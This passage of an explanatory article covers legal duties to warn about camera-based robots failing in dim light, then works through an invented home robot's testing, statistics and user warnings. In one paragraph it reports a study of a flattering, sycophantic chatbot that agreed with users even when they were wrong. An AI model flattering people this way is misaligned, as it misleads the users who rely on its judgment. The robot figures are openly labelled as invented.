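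In the United States, people injured by a product mostly rely on state law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a product as defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence makes the product not reasonably safe. The injured person generally also has to show that a proper warning would have made a difference, so a claim may fail if, for example, a hospital would have run the robot in the dark despite the warning.

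It is harder for a manufacturer to call a risk unforeseeable once several papers have measured it. A warning that "performance may vary with lighting" might be inadequate because it doesn't help a nurse decide when to switch the robot off. Even if the warning is good, a court may find the design defective if a safer one was available at reasonable cost.

### A delivery robot in a dim hospital corridor

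Suppose an EU hospital buys a new robot in March 2027 to carry meals and linen. The robot uses cameras and a VLM to detect obstacles. At night the staff dim the corridor lights. The robot fails to detect a walking frame and knocks it over. Nobody is hurt.

The manufacturer's first duty was to deliver the robot with instructions covering its intended use and residual risks. If the manufacturer knew that the robot misses objects in dim light and couldn't prevent this, the instructions should have included a warning. The VLM's developer had no specific duty under the Machinery Regulation to tell the manufacturer about such limits, unless it sold the model as a safety component. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have had to secure that information by contract.

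The hospital should tell the manufacturer about the collision, but the Machinery Regulation doesn't require it to. The regulation places duties on manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives, and the hospital is only a user. But general EU workplace law requires the hospital, as an employer, to assess the risk and inform its staff. It could, for example, tell the night shift to keep the lights on while the robot is running.

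A manufacturer that has reason to believe its robot doesn't meet the regulation's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the robot endangers people, the manufacturer must also immediately inform the national authorities. Because the manufacturer might argue that one toppled walking frame proves nothing, the hospital has good reason to record the light level, the time and the camera images, and to repeat the situation with an empty robot and nobody nearby.

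The next table compares this with a delivery robot and a surgical robot that reach the market after 2 August 2028, assuming the AI in both is high-risk.

| Who tells whom | Delivery robot, 2027 | Delivery robot, after August 2028 | Surgical robot, after August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer to hospital, at delivery | Intended use and residual risks | Also accuracy, and circumstances that affect it | The same, directly under Article 13 |
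| Hospital to staff | Risks, under workplace law | The same | Also that they will be subject to a high-risk AI system, before first use |
| Hospital to manufacturer, after a near miss | No explicit duty | No explicit duty planned | Without undue delay, if there is reason to suspect a risk |
| Hospital to authorities, after a near miss | No explicit duty | No explicit duty planned | The same, and the hospital must suspend use |
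| Manufacturer to authorities | Immediately, if a robot that breaches the rules endangers people | Also serious incidents | Serious incidents, mainly under medical device law |

The entries for the delivery robot after August 2028 depend on how the Commission writes the new requirements. If it copies the AI Act's deadlines, the manufacturer will have at most 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it, or 10 days if someone has died. The toppled walking frame wouldn't count as a serious incident, so the authorities might not learn of the problem until the robot injures a patient.

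The table does not include patients or visitors. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people about some AI systems that make or support decisions about them, but only if those systems are high-risk because of their use. A patient who walks down the corridor at night may therefore never learn that the robot has trouble detecting a walking frame.

### No light level and no test in the dark

None of these laws sets a minimum light level in lux for a robot that relies on cameras. The Machinery Regulation requires built-in lamps where their absence would create a risk even in normal ambient light, but it doesn't define "normal". Building codes contain figures, such as 1 lux for emergency lighting, but those are for people finding the exit.

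The laws don't require a test in the dark, or specify how many trials a manufacturer must run, which objects it should use or what share of them the robot may miss. They also don't explicitly require a robot to detect when its cameras have become unreliable and warn someone. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns this function.

A single legal minimum for light would be too strict for some robots and too lax for others, because the light a robot needs depends on its camera and training. A required test method would avoid this problem. Manufacturers could choose their own minimum, as long as they measured how often the robot succeeded at several light levels, named the camera and its settings, and published the results. The standards that the EU is still waiting for could include such a method.

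## Writing a statement of limits: a worked example

Until a law prescribes a test for dim light, deployers have to design their own. Suppose a company rents out the TC-1, a home robot with wheels, one arm and a VLA. When someone tells it to "clear the table", it moves the dishes one at a time into a tray on its back. The robot, the company, its customers and all their data are invented, but the studies named in this example are real.

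### Listing the operating conditions

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, recommend that a safety claim specify the users, the task, the environment, the permitted kinds of contact and any training it assumes. The company's first list follows this advice:

- An adult starts the robot, and children may be in the room.
- The robot moves dishes and leaves everything else on the table.
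- The dishes are empty plates, bowls, mugs and glasses, up to 20 at a time.
- The table is indoors, flat and 70 to 78 centimetres high.
- The light is whatever the family has on at dinner.
- The arm should not touch anyone.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They asked developers to list the factors that might affect a model's performance and the factors they had tested, and to explain any difference. They noted that face detection often works less well in low light, and that results for different lighting would help users. Their sample card, for a smile detector, lists lighting as a factor but gives results only by age and gender, because the photo collection had no labels for light. Model cards have since become common, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them, but those for robot models still rarely include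 results by light level.

### Choosing the tests

The company can't test every combination of conditions, so it concentrates on light and crowded tables. VLAs can fail abruptly in dim light and often do worse when two conditions change at once.

In a pilot, staff try 60 dishes from ordinary shops, five times each in bright light. The robot fails nearly every time on the six clear glasses, so the company takes clear glass off its list and continues with the other 54 dishes. Testing a variety of dishes matters because the sample size for a claim about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects, not the number of trials, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out. For example, 300 attempts with one mug would reveal little about how the robot handles a family's own mugs.

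Before the main trials, staff define success as the robot putting the dish in the tray within 60 seconds, without a spill, a breakage or human help. They also decide to support a condition only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the success rate is at least 85%, the robot drops or spills at most 2% of the dishes, and no incident could have injured someone. Setting this standard after the trials would tempt them to fit it to the results.

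To count possible injuries without hurting anyone, staff lay an artificial hand with a force sensor on the table and switch off the laser scanner that normally stops the arm near people. They count a hard blow to the hand or a dish falling towards a chair as a possible injury.

### Measuring the light at the table

Staff lay a light meter flat on the table and take readings at the centre and the four corners. They use the lowest reading, because a dish can stand anywhere on the table.

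The readings can differ a lot. Suppose a small lamp hangs 80 centimetres above the centre of the table. A corner 80 centimetres to the side is about 1.4 times as far from the lamp, which halves the light, and the light arrives at an angle of 45 degrees, which reduces the remainder by 29%. If the centre receives 200 lux, the corner receives about 71.

Staff close the blinds so that passing clouds can't change the light level during a test. They use white lamps and record the camera's exposure and gain, because a limit in lux means little without those settings.

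The company also needs to know how often families eat in dim light. With permission, it puts light loggers on some customers' tables for a month. About a fifth of the dishes are lit at roughly 50 lux, and the rest at 100 lux or more.

### Results by condition

Each row of the table covers 300 trials, with the conditions in random order so that wear on the arm doesn't coincide with one light level. An incident counts once, under its worst consequence. All figures are invented.

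| Light at the darkest point, dishes on the table | Cleared | 95% interval | Left on the table | Dropped or spilled | Possible injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lux, 10 dishes | 288 (96%) | 92–98% | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 lux, 10 dishes | 285 (95%) | 90–97% | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 lux, 10 dishes | 282 (94%) | 89–97% | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 50 lux, 10 dishes | 180 (60%) | 52–67% | 84 | 30 | 6 |
| 300 lux, 20 dishes | 276 (92%) | 85–96% | 20 | 4 | 0 |
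| 100 lux, 20 dishes | 234 (78%) | 69–85% | 50 | 15 | 1 |

Dimming the light from 300 to 100 lux lowers performance by 2 percentage points, and doubling the number of dishes lowers it by 4. Both changes together lower it by 18, which testing each change separately would not have shown.

### An average that describes nobody's dinner

On tables with ten dishes, the robot clears 95% in good light (the three brighter levels combined) and 60% in dim light. With a fifth of the work in dim light, its average success rate is

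0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

A customer who reads "88%" will expect about one failure per table of ten dishes. At a dimly lit table there are four.

The average also depends on the mix of conditions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a robot's performance as an average over a chosen distribution of environments, including their lighting. With no change in its abilities, the robot would average 77.5% in December if half of the dishes were in dim light, and about 93% in June if only a twentieth were.

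Averaging hides even more about injuries. The six incidents at 50 lux occurred in 2% of the trials there, but the average across all the work is only 0.4%. That average doesn't show that all six happened in dim light, where a lamp might have prevented them.

### What 300 trials without an injury can show

None of the 300 trials at 100 lux with ten dishes produced a possible injury, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1% and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no possible injuries in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so at 95% confidence the true rate is at most about 1%.

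Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit for its rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. With the TC-1, an observer across the room could miss a blow that the force sensor records.

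Success rates from smaller tests are much less certain. According to *Physical AI* (2026), 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%. *RoboLab* (2026) reports an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points after 10 trials when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task.

These calculations assume independent trials, but a plate that the robot pushes sideways may block the next one. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns that counting such dependent jobs separately understates the uncertainty. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of dishes per table and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten dishes and a correlation of 0.1, 300 trials count as only about 158 independent trials, and the upper limit for injuries rises from 1% to 1.9%. The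 company can't estimate ρ from a series without incidents, so 0.1 is an assumption, which the intervals in the table also use.

### Failures that waste time and failures that injure

If the robot leaves a mug on the table, the family loses a few seconds, but a blow to a child's face could do lasting damage. Pagliarani and colleagues define risk as a combination of the severity and likelihood of harm. A success rate covers only part of the likelihood and counts leaving the mug and hitting the child as equal failures. The company therefore reports lost time, damage and possible injuries separately. In good light with ten dishes, 39 of the 45 failures only wasted time.

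Even a low injury rate matters. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot acting as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. The TC-1 handles about 30 dishes a day, or 10,950 a year, so an injury rate of 1% per dish would mean about 110 incidents per household per year. Pooling the 900 injury-free trials in good light lowers the upper limit on the rate to a third of a percent, which would still allow about 37 incidents per household per year.

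To rule out a rate above one incident per household per year, the company would need about 33,000 trials without an incident. At two minutes each, they would take 46 days of round-the-clock testing. The company would have to repeat the trials after every update to the model.

Limiting the severity is more practical. Ordinary control software, independent of the VLA, caps the arm's speed and force, so the limit doesn't depend on how often the VLA makes a mistake. Staff drive the arm into a sensor 50 times at the highest permitted speed and never measure more than 40 newtons. However, Pagliarani and colleagues point out that acceptable force depends on the person and the part of the body, so a limit suitable for an adult's hand may be too high for a toddler's face. The company keeps the laser scanner, which also works in the dark, and excludes knives and hot food.

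### Conditions that nobody listed

Nobody can list in advance every unfamiliar condition a robot might meet in a family's home, such as cats, birthday candles or patterned tablecloths. The company can instead list the conditions it has tested and treat all others as unsupported, which means it has no evidence on whether the robot is safe in them.

Taken literally, though, this reply would exclude every home, because the company has never tested the robot on this family's table. It would protect the company legally more than it would protect customers. The company needs evidence about how homes ordinarily differ, and it can get some without listing every difference.

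The company chooses 30 customers' homes at random and has the robot clear 50 dishes in each, in good light. The robot clears at least 85% of the dishes in 28 of them. It falls short in one home with a glass tabletop and another with a red lampshade, neither of which anyone had thought to test. The company adds both to its exclusions. With two failures in 30 homes, the robot could still fall below 85% in up to about 20% of similar homes. The caps on speed and force apply even when nobody predicted the cause of a failure.

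### A warning or a built-in stop?

The robot meets the company's standard on tables with ten dishes at 100 lux but not at 50. Its success rate could fall below the standard anywhere between those levels, so the company sets the minimum light level at 100 lux. On tables with twenty dishes, the robot meets the standard at 300 lux but not at 100. A rule allowing twenty dishes in bright light and ten otherwise would be hard to remember, so the company sets the maximum at ten dishes at any permitted light level.

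Most people don't read manuals, so the family may never see these limits if the company puts them only there. Blackler, Gomez and colleagues (2016) found this in *Life is too short to RTFM*, using questionnaires with 170 people and two six-month studies with 15 more.

People who know about a limit may still not act on it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking straight at the object, although they had been given explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. They apparently expected the car to avoid it.

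People can also trust a robot that has just failed. In a mock fire described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), all 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. An experimenter had even told some volunteers in the same research that the robot had broken down, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Smoke and an alarm put the volunteers under pressure that a family at dinner doesn't face. But *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) found overtrust in a calmer setting, where a family healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. The overtrust occurred whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency.

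A warning label may change what people think of an AI system without changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but didn't reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. This result may not apply to a warning about a robot's limits in dim light, because anyone can see that a room is dark, which makes darkness easier to allow for than flattery.

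Other research supports some kinds of warning. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) combined results from 66 articles and found that labels about using a product safely had a stronger effect on behaviour (r = 0.39, where 0 means no effect) than labels urging people to cut down or stop (r = 0.18). "Switch on the ceiling light" is a safe-use instruction, so it may work better than the experiments with drivers and chatbots suggest.

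Experiencing a limit may help more than reading about it. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) put 45 people through five drives in a simulator. For 23 people, the driving system regularly reached a limit, sounded a warning and handed back control four seconds later. For the other 22, it worked without such interruptions. When the system failed without warning on the last drive, those who had experienced its limits reacted significantly faster. They had also practised taking over more, so awareness of the limits may not be the only reason. One person in that group crashed and two in the other did, which is too few crashes to compare the groups.

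The company therefore builds the light limit into the robot. Before starting, the arm holds an upward-facing light sensor over each corner of the table, and repeats the readings between dishes. The sensor may read up to 15% too high, so the robot works only at readings of at least 120 lux. In 60 tests below the limit, the robot never starts, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

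If nobody switches on a lamp, this stop lowers the share of all dishes the robot clears from 88% to 76%, because the robot no longer attempts the fifth of dishes that are in dim light. But it also reduces drops and spills from 25 to about 5 in every 1,000 dishes, and it would have prevented the six incidents at 50 lux. A company that advertised only its average success rate would have a reason to leave the stop out.

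At delivery, the installer dims the lamp to show the family that the robot won't start in low light. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before using it alone. After the demonstration, the family might assume that the robot detects every unsuitable condition, so the installer also tells them that it can't recognise a red lampshade.

### What triggers a revision

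A new version of the VLA requires a retest, as does a different camera or exposure setting. Less obvious changes also require one. *Physical AI* notes that changing how often a robot computes its movements, or how many past images it uses, alters the system under test. Mitchell and colleagues likewise wanted a new model card with every release.

A retest of 300 trials detects only large changes. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each version. A small decline may therefore first show up in customers' homes.

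The company checks each robot's last 100 dishes. If the true failure rate is still 5%, a robot has only about a 1% chance of failing on 11 or more of them, so the company looks at the records of any robot that does. With 500 robots, about six would reach that number by chance at each check. After even a single possible injury, the company stops the robot and reviews the statement.

### The finished statement

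This is the version for the deployer's staff. Every entry is invented.

| TC-1, software 4.2 | Limit or result | Evidence | Outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | White, at least 100 lux at the darkest corner | 94–96% of dishes cleared at 100–300 lux, 60% at 50 lux | Robot refuses to start or pauses |
| Dishes | Up to 10, empty and opaque; no cutlery or hot food | 54 dishes; clear glasses nearly always failed | No automatic stop; user must remove them |
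| Place | Flat indoor table, 70–78 cm high, not glass | 28 of 30 homes met the standard | No automatic stop |
| People | Nobody within 1 metre | Scanner stopped the arm in 300 of 300 approaches | Arm stops |
| Lost time | About 4% of dishes stay on the table | 39 of 900 trials in good light | User clears them |
| Damage | About 0.7% of dishes fall or spill | 6 of 900 trials | User cleans up and reports breakages |
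| Possible injury | None observed; true rate could be 0.6% without the scanner | 0 of 900 trials, allowing for dependence | Stop the robot and review the statement |
| Contact force | At most 40 newtons | 50 collisions at full permitted speed | Withdraw the robot |
| Camera | Original camera, 10-millisecond exposure, fixed gain | Same settings in all trials | Retest before use |
| Not tested | Outdoor tables, candlelight, pets on the table | None | Unsupported |

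The family needs far less. Many manufacturers would write that the robot "may not work well in low light". A parent who reads this can't tell whether a side lamp gives enough light, what might go wrong or what to do about it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) notes that people can stop noticing repeated warnings, and suggests that they may take a vague disclaimer as a sign of honesty instead of a reason for caution.

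Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested more specific messages. They gave 225 people classification tasks, some with help from an AI system that was often wrong about certain kinds of cases. For those cases, one group saw messages such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". In two of the three tasks, people with both the AI system and the messages were significantly more accurate than people working alone. Without the messages, the AI system did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

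The messages helped people correct the system when it confused two kinds of woodpecker. They didn't help with the flagged hotel reviews, probably because people who knew that the system was unreliable still couldn't tell whether a review was fake. A warning therefore also has to include something the user can do. Cabrera and colleagues recommend messages that are actionable, simple and limited to common or serious problems. The company's text for families follows that advice:

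> Before you press Start, switch on the ceiling light. Take away glasses, cutlery and anything hot, and leave no more than ten dishes. If the table is too dark, the robot can miss dishes or knock them over. It will stop, show an amber light and play the words "too dark". Switch on another lamp and press Start again, or clear the table yourself. Don't use the robot on a glass table or under a coloured lamp. It can't detect either problem. Stay at least a metre away. The arm stops if anyone comes closer. Even in good light, about one dish in twenty will stay on the table or fall. If the arm hits someone or a dish breaks, press the red button and call us.

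The second paragraph names the condition, the likely error, the robot's response and what the user should do. It leaves out the lux figure because few families own a light meter and the robot measures the light for them.

The company should still test the text. It can give the card to 20 people who have never used the robot, in a dim dining room, and count how many switch on a lamp. Pagliarani and colleagues prefer this kind of evidence to questionnaires, citing a study in which people obeyed a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it less reliable. If several people keep pressing Start in the dark, the company can reword the card or fit the robot with a lamp.
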